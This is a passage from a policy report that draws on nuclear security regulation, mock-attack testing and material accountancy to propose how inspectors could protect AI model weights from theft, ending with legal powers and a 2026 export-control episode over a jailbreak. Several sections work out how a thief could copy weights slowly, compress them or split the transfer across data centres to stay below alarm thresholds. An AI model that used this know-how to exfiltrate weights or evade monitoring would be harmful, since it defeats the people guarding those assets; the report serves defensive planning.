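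Under the outcome rule, the developer might claim that it will stop any theft before 20 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of the 2-terabyte file, has left. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy 20 gigabytes in under three minutes. With the response times assumed earlier, the developer would take 90 minutes to cut the connection, and by then the thief would have a third of the file. If the hardware limited transfers to a thousandth of that speed, the thief would need about 44 hours to take 20 gigabytes.

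| | Checklist rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast connection, with monitoring and annual tests** | Passes | Fails, because a third of the file escapes |
| **Capped connection, with the same monitoring and tests** | Passes | Passes, if the alarm works as claimed |
| **Capped connection, but no annual test** | Fails | Depends on what other evidence the developer has |
| **What the inspector needs** | The logs and the test report | The skill to question the figures and repeat the test |
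| **How to prove a breach** | Show that a log or test is missing | Show that the thief could succeed, or that the developer broke its plan |
| **What happens when technology changes** | The government may have to rewrite the rule | The developer has to revise its case |

The fast connection would fail under both rules if the checklist capped outgoing data, but somebody would have to think of the cap before writing the list. Under the outcome rule, an inspector can object to the fast connection even if no official has written a rule about it. This would fill the gap in DCSA's method, under which a developer with no rulebook to break would start with a perfect record.

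The inspector should still be suspicious of the claim, because a thief who stayed below the alarm's threshold could take the whole file through the capped connection in about six months. British nuclear sites have to prepare for thieves who steal small quantities of plutonium repeatedly, and the developer should likewise add up what leaves its servers over months. The developer should also explain why 1 per cent of the file would be useless to a thief, and do the same calculation for compressed versions of the model.

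Because ONR prefers to remove risks, the inspector would ask how many copies of the model the developer needs. Each data centre that runs the current model needs a copy, but the developer may also have kept dozens of half-trained versions on ordinary storage. Deleting those versions, or encrypting them and guarding the key, might reduce the risk more cheaply than monitoring every server that stores them.

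The developer would have to update its case as it trained new models. ONR estimated that a nuclear company would need about 600 hours to update its plan for the new principles. If the example developer spent as long on the update for each of its three new models a year, the work would occupy roughly one full-time employee, which it could easily afford. Waiting for an inspector to approve each revision could harm it much more, since a competitor might release a model in the meantime.

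ONR faced a milder version of this problem and announced a new principle on managing change when it revised the framework in 2022. A company assesses how much a proposed change could harm security if it were badly planned or carried out, and gives riskier changes more scrutiny. The example developer could use the same method. It could install a new model on machines the inspectorate had already approved and just notify the inspectors. It should have to wait for approval before moving the weights to another rented data centre, where the landlord might control the outgoing connection.

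## Testing defences with mock attacks

An inspector who reads a security plan and counts the guards cannot tell how they would perform in an attack. Nuclear regulators therefore also use performance tests. The most elaborate is the force-on-force exercise, a mock armed attack on the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that these exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to spot in security plans, even at power plants that have been through several. For example, some guards had to learn to move and identify targets in ways that reduced the risk of shooting each other.

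### The American exercises

The NRC began the exercises in 1991. It tested each plant once every eight years until the attacks of 11 September 2001, and once every three years after that, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In 2005, Congress made it a legal requirement to test each plant at least once every three years. The statute, quoted in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), requires exercises to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". It also requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

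Under the procedure used in 2025, inspectors spend a week touring the plant and playing out attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. Over the next two weeks, the mock attackers rehearse, while plant staff prepare the simulations and can object to anything they consider unrealistic. Some staff therefore know the plan of attack and must keep it from the guards for the test to work. The mock attack takes place in the final week.

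Both sides in a mock attack carry weapons that fire blanks, along with laser equipment that registers hits. One group of guards takes part while the normal guard force continues to protect the plant.

The attackers come from two teams, and the nuclear industry manages both. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, runs one, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run the other. NRC inspectors and the military advisers supervise them, but the attackers' managers still have an interest in the guards winning.

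At a power plant, the attackers try to simulate destroying a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or spent fuel. The NRC also tests two fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium, where the guards must prevent theft as well as sabotage. The table gives the latest published results, from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

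| Outcome | What it means at a power plant | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective** | The guards protected the target set and followed the approved plan | 30 |
| **Marginal** | The attackers "destroyed" part of the target set | 1 |
| **Ineffective** | The attackers "destroyed" all of it | 2 |
| **Indeterminate** | A fault in the exercise made the result unreliable | 0 |

The NRC cancelled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a gap in federal funding. About one exercise in 11 was less than effective, whereas only about one DCSA review in 100 finds a company out of general conformity.

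After an ineffective exercise, the plant takes temporary measures where needed and works on a permanent fix. All eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025 led to a "green" finding, the least serious of four grades, which requires no further action from the NRC once the plant has corrected the fault. For more serious failings, the NRC can fine a plant or order it to shut down.

Guards used to lose much more often. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that attackers won at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though the plants had strengthened their defences beforehand. Lyman, an industry critic who works at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts that security has improved significantly since. But the NRC supplied the attackers then, so guards could be losing less often partly because their opponents are easier.

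### Plants that test themselves

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners gave plants a larger role in their own tests. A plant can now help write the scenario, but the NRC still chooses the target. Inspectors will stop calling exercises effective or ineffective, and losing an exercise will no longer count as a finding in itself. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will observe a single exercise run by the plant, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

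Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the people who run a plant know its buildings best, so involving them will make the scenarios more realistic. He also expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won. The NRC's staff had found that labelling the outcomes led to disputes over scenarios. Lyman replies that letting a plant run its own test gives it too many chances to favour the guards. He calls the plan "legally dubious" and points out that the NRC's staff had not even offered it as an option.

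Groom is probably right that people hide fewer mistakes when the consequences are milder. But the NRC could have removed the penalty, which was already small, and still reported formal outcomes. Its staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would no longer contain them. The public would then lose one of the few figures that measure whether a site can stop an attacker.

British nuclear sites run their own response exercises while ONR's inspectors observe. The armed officers at the most sensitive sites belong to a police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, so an exercise also tests how well the police and the operator's staff work together. Inspectors can learn a lot from the discussion afterwards, especially whether managers admit what went wrong. But they have to recognise when the operator has proposed an easy scenario. ONR also does not appear to publish a yearly count of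 results like the American one.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the site, and in 2012 one contractor ran it and another guarded it. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

Early on 28 July 2012, three anti-war protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. One of them was an 82-year-old nun (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*). They defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer, but did not get inside.

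Several alarms went off. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the protesters even though they appeared in the picture. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance.

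The first officer to reach the protesters stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call, and told investigators he noticed them only when they walked up and "surrendered". He did not draw his weapon, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor eventually took control and the site went into lockdown.

A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Y-12 had not classed its cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. Another security device had a broken feature that, if working, would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. Staff had tested the device only by checking that it sent a signal, and nobody knew how long the feature had been broken.

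Since at least 2010, officials had received quarterly reports describing Y-12's security systems and guards as performing well, but the reports relied on the contractors' own assessments. In May 2012 a DOE review concluded that intruders would very probably be detected. The review examined only the alarm system and did not test whether the guards would respond properly.

Managers and federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. Federal officials said that under the system for overseeing contractors, they could not order repairs while the contractor had a substitute in place, such as a guard sent to look. The inspector general also heard that frequent false alarms and too much reliance on substitutes may have made the guards complacent.

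Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the break-in and began repairs, though one repaired camera failed again within days. DOE temporarily suspended nuclear operations, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012), and told the main contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. It also put the guards under that contractor, so one organisation managed the guards and their equipment. The site added barriers around the building and reduced false alarms.

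### Guards who saw the test

A month after the break-in, DOE sent inspectors to Y-12 to test the guards. On the night of 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) confirmed that the questions and answers had reached many captains, lieutenants and ordinary guards.

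The test leaked after DOE's inspectors sent it to the site's main contractor to check the questions for accuracy, because federal officials at many sites did not know enough to do so. The contractor forwarded it to the guard company, where an officer distributed it as a study aid and wrote that "it would not be a good idea for these to be left lying around."

The guard company's staff said nobody had meant to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence of intent to cheat, but doubted their account. DOE's inspectors rewrote the test before anyone took it. An official of the main contractor said he had shared inspection material with guard managers at another site in a similar way, so other tests may have leaked without anyone noticing.

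Shortly before a mock attack on the Y-12 nuclear site in Oak Ridge on 26 June 2003, two guards saw computer simulations of all four scenarios. The test was meant to produce realistic data for the site's security plan, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), so a false result could have weakened the defences for years. People also told the inspector general of improper conduct in Oak Ridge tests going back to the mid-1980s. Guards had learned in advance which building and wall the attackers would choose, and whether they would use a diversion, according to the passage quoted in POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*.

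The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* adds that staff had set up barricades before tests and that guards had departed from the normal response plan to improve their performance. A site that does this can win even against mock attackers who perform perfectly, but the test then measures temporary defences instead of the site's usual ones.

### Why sites still get notice

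Even without cheating, a site with advance notice of a mock attack can repair its cameras and put its best guards on duty. If it defeats the attackers, the result therefore shows how it performs at its best rather than on an ordinary night, when a real intruder would come.

Announcing a mock attack still has good justifications. Nuclear guards carry loaded weapons, so a surprise attack could get someone killed. Notice also lets a site bring in a separate group of guards for the exercise, so that the site stays protected. Organisers can repeat a planned scenario later, or at a similar site, and compare the results. A loss is especially worrying when the site has had weeks to prepare.

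Safety also requires artificial rules, such as pauses and simulated explosions, which can favour either side. The NRC plans to stop staging some tactics that it considers too hard to simulate fairly, and to check those risks in other inspections. The industry is developing a scoring system, subject to NRC review, that would limit how many possible advantages a scenario can give the attackers. This would keep exercises within what a private guard force can reasonably face, but if real attackers are likely to exceed the limit, someone other than the guards has to be ready for them.

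A regulator could combine announced exercises with small surprise tests. Inspectors could tell a supervisor in advance, set off one alarm on an ordinary night, and time how long someone takes to check it. They could also test every feature of a security device and read the previous six months of repair records, so that a camera repaired the day before their visit would not mislead them. These checks would have had a good chance of finding the problems at Y-12 before the protesters did.

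### A mock theft at the example developer

Surprise tests would be much safer at an AI developer than at a nuclear site, because a mock theft of model weights needs no guns. The mock attackers could still interrupt the service or expose the real weights. To avoid this, they could try to steal a harmless file of the same size that the developer protects in the same way as the weights. Two senior people outside the security team could know about the test in advance, so that they could stop it in an emergency.

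The inspectorate should turn the intelligence agencies' description of the attackers into a scenario. The developer should be able to object that a scenario is dangerous, but not that it is too difficult. The inspectorate should also choose and pay the attacking team, because a team hired by the developer might go easy on a customer it hoped to keep.

A foreign intelligence service can wait a year for an employee to make a mistake, but a test may last only a few weeks. The mock attackers should therefore start with some of the access a patient attacker would eventually gain, such as the login of one of the 200 people who can read the weights. The test should also require them to get the weights out of the building or network. Most of the American exercises are a poor model for this requirement, because saboteurs at a power plant can succeed without escaping.

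The inspectorate could copy the NRC's "marginal" category. If the developer has promised to stop any theft before 20 gigabytes have left, and the team gets 12 out, the developer has kept its promise but should find out why the alarm took so long.

One passed exercise would show only that this team failed in the time it had. It would be weak evidence that the developer could stop a more skilled team or a bribed administrator, or that the servers it installs for its next model will be secure. The developer could also pass by luck. If its defences would stop a team like this one only half the time, it would have a 50 per cent chance of passing one exercise, a 12.5 per cent chance of passing three in a row and about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing ten.

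Those figures hold only if each attempt is independent, so the inspectorate should vary the teams and their routes. It should also test more often than the NRC does, because AI models change so quickly. Digital defences seem to need particular attention, since cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at American nuclear power plants in 2025. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as plants gain experience, and has decided to inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two.

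If the team steals the file, the developer should immediately close the route the team used and have a different team test the defences within weeks. It should also search its logs for anyone who used the same route before the test, because a real thief may have found it first.

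## Counting nuclear material, and why weights cannot be counted the same way

A mock theft shows whether a skilled team could take the weights, but not whether a real thief already has. Nuclear inspectors look for past losses through material accountancy, which means measuring the material a plant still holds and comparing the result with its records. The IAEA relies on this method for safeguards (its checks on whether a state has diverted material), and operators can use the same figures to look for theft by their own staff.

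### The material balance

A plant's staff usually take stock once a year. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the stock in the books and the stock that staff actually find:

**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Receipts include anything the plant produces, and shipments include waste that staff have measured and thrown away. If a store starts the year with 100 sealed fuel rods, receives 40 and ships 30, it should hold 110. If staff count 109, either a rod is missing or someone made a mistake.

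Loose material is harder to count. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. Staff estimate how much plutonium is in a tank by measuring the volume of liquid and analysing a sample, and both measurements are slightly wrong. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste. MUF at such a plant is therefore almost never zero. It can even be negative, in which case the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

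The IAEA wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for manufacturing waste. The table also shows how quickly a well-prepared state could turn each material into bomb parts, and the IAEA's goals for detecting a sudden loss, as given in the 2001 edition of its glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
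|---|---|---|---|
| **Separated plutonium** | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| **Highly enriched uranium** | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| **Plutonium in used fuel** | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| **Uranium enriched to less than 20%** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's detection goals only roughly match the time a state would need to make weapon parts. A state starting with plutonium metal could finish the parts weeks before the detection deadline. The IAEA also allows itself more time in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

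### How large a loss would stand out?

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the standard error of its yearly balance (the typical size of the mistake) is 1 per cent of that, or 80 kg.

Inspectors first decide how many false alarms they can tolerate. If they investigate whenever MUF exceeds 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg, measurement error alone will trigger an investigation in 5 per cent of years. But if someone stole exactly 132 kg, inspectors would investigate only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.65 standard errors larger, or about 3.3 in total. That is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

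The theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an investigation only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

### The debate over large plants

These inputs are invented, but in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same calculation for Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant planned in Japan, and got 246 kg. Lyman (2005) reports this estimate in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and argues that little had improved since. The IAEA once used this formula to set a realistic target for accountancy but later dropped the target. Lyman suspects that dropping it helped conceal how poor the method was.

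The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives 1 per cent as the expected error for plutonium reprocessing. The agency set that figure in the 1970s as a level plants could achieve in normal operation, so a modern plant may do better.

One remedy is to take stock more often, because less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. For the invented plant, with the same 1 per cent error:

| Time between balances | Plutonium handled | Standard error | Loss with a 95% chance of detection |
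|---|---|---|---|
| **A year** | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| **A month** | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| **A week** | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

In theory, weekly balances would reveal the sudden theft of a single significant quantity, as Miller also found for a large plant. But a full stocktake takes about a week, which would leave the plant no time to operate. Operators can instead measure the plutonium while it is still in the pipes and tanks, but this adds errors that the table does not include. Weekly tests would also produce two or three false alarms a year at the 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

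A thief could take a little material each week. If the measurement error comes from a badly calibrated instrument, it repeats every week, so the uncertainty over a year is still 80 kg.

Seals and cameras give inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on weighing the material. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the inspector closed it. Cameras record what happens between inspections, and radiation detectors at the exits can reveal plutonium being taken out. A thief has to get past all of these and also keep the loss within the measurement error. But a broken seal does not prove that material is missing. To find out, the IAEA measures the material again, and if the material is loose, this brings back some of the original uncertainty.

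Lyman describes a case that shows how long a discrepancy can last. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator blamed plutonium stuck inside the equipment, but inspectors could not measure it well enough to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. After spending $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, the operator announced in 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

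At Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Safeguards staff noticed a discrepancy in the material accounts in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. Accountancy was useful because it revealed a problem before the safety instruments gave any warning, but a thief would have had eight months before anyone noticed.

Lyman makes a strong case that accountancy alone can't reliably detect the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium from a large plant. He says less about how likely a thief is to get the plutonium past the cameras and exit detectors. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success mainly to full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Lyman regards this reliance on cooperation as a weakness, since inspectors most need safeguards to work where they can't count on it.

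### The missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania, partly from highly enriched uranium that belonged to the US government. The General Accounting Office (1967), as GAO was then called, published its totals from its start in 1957 to the end of 1966. NUMEC had received about 21,750 kg of uranium-235, shipped 19,865 kg and still held 1,625 kg. Since it had started with nothing, the balance is:

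**0 + 21,750 − 19,865 − 1,625 = 260 kg**

That was only 1.2 per cent of what the company had received, but more than ten times the modern significant quantity for highly enriched uranium.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated the industry, had already investigated a shortage of 178 kg of uranium. According to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, the AEC could not attribute 93.8 kg of this to any known kind of loss. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium and later argued that the unexplained part had also been lost in processing. That was possible, since the company described one of its jobs as "an extremely dirty and dusty process".

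Others suspected that agents had taken the uranium to Israel for nuclear weapons. A former employee said in 1980 that he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like uranium canisters onto a truck at the plant in 1965. The CIA reportedly found traces of American enriched uranium near Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. The Justice Department chose not to prosecute NUMEC's president.

Mattson, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission official, calls the evidence of a theft "strong but not incontrovertible". Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) write in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* that the evidence persuaded them that Israel stole uranium from the plant. A 1978 GAO study, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, found that every investigation had "ended with no definitive answer".

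Accountancy showed how much uranium was missing, but GAO's auditors could not trace where it went because NUMEC's records did not link losses to particular jobs, parts of the plant or periods.

The AEC's policy had contributed to the problem. In 1955 it decided not to impose special accounting rules, because it expected prudent companies to look after valuable material that they would have to pay for if they lost it. It changed its mind in 1966, and the next year it approved rules that required certain companies to have written accounting procedures and take stock at least once a year. NUMEC's payment covered the price of the uranium but not the damage a bomb could do. AI developers have a similar financial reason to guard their weights, but a company considers its own losses, which may be far less than the harm to everyone else.

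### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Even a poor material balance can help detect theft, because whoever takes 8 kg of plutonium leaves 8 kg less behind. The same method can't detect the copying of model weights, because the original file remains intact.

Suppose the example developer keeps one copy of its weights in each of its three data centres, and a thief copies the weights from one of them. The developer started with three copies, recorded no additions or deletions, and still has three, so its balance is exactly zero.

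Staff can use a checksum to confirm that each copy of the weights is perfect. A checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Checksums are a good defence against tampering, but they still match after someone steals a copy. Better instruments could reduce the 264 kg at the reprocessing plant, but they would not help with weights, because the measurement is already exact and the theft leaves no shortage to measure.

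Governments have long had this problem with paper documents. The NISPOM requires contractors to number Top Secret documents in series, record who receives them and take an inventory every year. An inventory can show that an original is missing, but not that someone has photocopied it. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, began photocopying the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret history of American policy in Vietnam. He took volumes out of the office to copy and then returned them, so a later inventory would have found every volume in place.

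The rules therefore also control copying. A contractor needs the government customer's consent to copy a Top Secret document for most purposes other than preparing work it owes under the contract. Under the NISPOM, a contractor may not need to number each Top Secret file on an approved computer system if it has other controls on who can see the files and how long it keeps them. Numbering makes little sense when a computer can make and delete several copies of a file in a day.

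### What an inspector could count instead

An inspector can't count stolen weights, but she can count the opportunities to steal them and some of the traces a theft would leave.

| What to count | What the inspector compares | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised copies** | The developer's register and the files on its servers and backups | A copy on a machine that nobody searches |
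| **Machines that hold weights** | The approved list and the machines actually in use | An approved machine that sends a copy elsewhere |
| **People and programs with access** | The approved list and the servers' permissions | Someone on the list who misuses that access |
| **Outgoing data** | The data that left and the transfers the developer can explain | A small leak, or a disk that someone carries out |

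An inspector counting copies of model weights should worry about extra copies as well as missing ones. If the register lists three copies and she finds four, someone has copied the file, probably through carelessness. A missing backup disk is also serious, because a thief can take a disk like any other physical object.

The number of copies may change from hour to hour, because a developer loads the model onto more machines when customers use it more. An inspector will find it easier to check a list of approved machines than to count copies.

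A tally of outgoing data is the closest equivalent to a material balance. A thief who copies the weights over a network has to send them out of the building, just as a plutonium thief has to get through an exit. The developer could add up everything its servers send out, then subtract the answers to customers, the approved transfers between data centres and anything else it can identify. Whatever remains is unaccounted for. Computers count data far more precisely than a reprocessing plant can weigh plutonium, but it is hard to establish that a transfer contains what its label says.

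The count also has to be protected from tampering. In 1966 the AEC's staff told its commissioners that their accounting system was based on a presumption of honesty and might not reveal a deliberate diversion, according to a document in Mattson's collection. An AI developer would have the same weakness if an administrator who could read the weights could also edit the logs. The developer should immediately send the logs to a separate system that those administrators can't change, and the inspectorate could keep a copy.

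Seals may be more useful for weights than accountancy is, because they reveal access and a thief needs access to make a copy. An inspector could seal a cabinet of backup disks and check the seal on her next visit. If someone had broken it, she could not check for theft by measuring the disks, as the IAEA would with plutonium, because the files would look the same whether or not someone had copied them. Unless the disks were encrypted and the key was safe, the developer should assume that a thief has the weights.

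### How long would the copy take?

The developer's 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. Sending it out over a link that carries 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

A link of that size could carry roughly 3 million tokens of answers a second, at about four bytes per token. The tighter limit considered earlier, a thousandth of a gigabit a second, would carry only about 30,000. That may be too little for a popular service, so the developer might have to apply the tighter limit to the machines that store weights and send customers' answers over a separate route.

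The 44-hour figure is for a thief who takes the full file and has sole use of the link. Compressing the file shortens the theft, but a thief who wants to avoid notice may take much longer.

| | Using the whole link | Using 1 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Full file, 2 terabytes** | 44 hours | 185 days |
| **Compressed to a quarter, 500 gigabytes** | 11 hours | 46 days |

If the developer could account for its outgoing traffic only to within 1 per cent, as in the reprocessing example, a slow theft could fall within that margin of error. A smaller margin would force the thief to go even slower, perhaps until a newer model had made the stolen one much less valuable. A thief with access to similar links at all three data centres could take a different third of the file from each and finish in about 15 hours.

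The IAEA's detection goals allow for the time it takes to turn plutonium into a bomb. A stolen model needs almost no further work, because a thief with suitable computers can run it as soon as the copy is complete. The developer therefore has to detect the theft before the transfer ends. An inspector who reads the logs once a month would be too late to stop an 11-hour theft, so the developer needs an automatic alarm that reacts within minutes and can cut the connection. The developer also needs to keep a running total of outgoing data over months to catch slow thefts.

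Neither measure would stop distillation, in which a rival imitates a model by querying it. The rival receives only answers that the developer meant to send, so the outgoing data would still balance. To look for distillation, the developer would have to examine what each customer asks and how often, and whether several accounts belong to the same customer.

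## What legal power would let an inspector into an AI developer

An inspector can search for stray copies or stage a mock theft only if she has access. A defence contractor grants that access by contract, signing a security agreement (DD Form 441) to get its facility clearance. The agreement gives officials the right to inspect the contractor's security at reasonable intervals. Either side can end it with 30 days' notice, but the contractor's duties continue for as long as it holds classified information.

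A nuclear operator has less choice, because it can avoid inspections only by giving up its reactor. American law forbids anyone to run a power reactor without a licence, and NRC rules require the licence holder to give inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

An AI developer needs no federal licence to train a model, and many could survive without government contracts. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI has no comparable history of regulation. An inspector who wants to see how a developer guards its weights therefore needs the developer's consent or a new law.

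### Buying the right to inspect

An agency that buys a model can make inspection a condition of the sale. Congress took a step toward this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which directed the Defense Department to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and to apply them through its contracts. The intelligence provisions passed with the act directed the NSA to prepare non-binding guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states.

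The president's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, also relies on contracts, though mostly for another purpose. It tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant an exception of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government uses its contracts to influence the companies that can build frontier models because it can't build them itself.

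Those policies include protecting the confidentiality of the AI systems that agencies use, so weight security could become a contract term. But the rule against disabling a system might delay the response to an intrusion. If an inspector found an intruder on a server that held the weights, the developer would need to disconnect the server within minutes, and the contract should allow this without waiting for an official's approval.

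The clause would also have to cover every copy of the weights, including those in commercial data centres. The example developer, which earns only 2 per cent of its revenue from classified contracts, might refuse such a broad clause.

### Making private weights secret

Officials ordinarily can't classify weights that a developer trains for its own customers, because Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced for it. The information must also fall within certain categories, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. A frontier model might well meet those last two requirements, so ownership is the main obstacle.

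The government could get round the ownership condition on classification by paying for the weights. If an agency commissioned a version of the example developer's model trained on military data, officials could classify that version but not the original. They could try to buy the original, but the developer would want a very high price, and if they seized it, the Constitution would require them to pay compensation. A president could instead remove the ownership condition, since it comes from an executive order, but that alone probably would not entitle officials to enter a company that had never signed a security agreement.

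Classification would also badly damage an ordinary business. All 200 people who can read the example developer's weights would need clearances, which would exclude most of the foreigners among them. The developer would have to remove the copy in the rented data centre abroad, and it could hardly keep serving the public from computers approved for classified work.

Nuclear secrets are an exception to the ownership rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material or its use to generate energy is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. This applies no matter who produced the data, so a private inventor's work can be secret from the moment she writes it down. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the label to privately developed information about SILEX, an Australian method of enriching uranium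 with lasers.

The Act would cover a model's weights only if they contained such data, perhaps because someone had trained the model on weapon designs. Skill at hacking or biology would not bring a model's weights under the Act. Congress could create a similar category for the weights of very capable models, which would give officials a reason to inspect developers that had never worked for the government.

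Courts have hardly tested whether a private work can be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. In 1979 the US government won a preliminary injunction that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the question. A similar law for AI could also make it a crime to publish some open-weight models. Unlike a nuclear physicist, who usually knows when she is working on a bomb, an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training.

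### Export controls

Export law, which is why some companies have technology control plans, applies to private technology even if it is unclassified. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights fit export law better than any other part of an AI system, because they are the technology itself. Controlling the export of weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the file.

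A Biden administration rule put some model weights on the export control list. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. If a later administration restored the rule, the example developer might need a licence to keep a copy of its weights in the data centre abroad. The Commerce Department could then attach conditions to the licence, such as a cap on outgoing data or a visit from an official.

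Export law would still leave large gaps. It treats lawful permanent residents like citizens, so an export control on weights would not have restricted the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder. It also regulates who receives technology rather than how well it is protected, so a developer could keep its weights on a badly protected server in the United States without a licence, as long as only Americans had permission to use it. Officials can demand an exporter's records, but they have no programme like DCSA's for checking how companies guard technology inside the country.

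### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's article carried by Mondaq. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

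The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help someone make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Both sides were arguing about what users could get the models to do, not about how well Anthropic guarded the weights.

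Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from everywhere. Harvard Law Review questions whether the law allows this. Someone who types a question into a hosted model sees only the answer, and Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that a rival might copy the model's abilities through distillation, but under the rules, potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

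Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also set out four commitments on working with the government, and GovConWire lists access to models before release as the first.

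The government took two products off the market within hours, but the letter did not provide for anyone to inspect a server. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees may exclude some of the people needed to fix the fault, so the letter could even have made the models less safe for a time.

### What companies have agreed to

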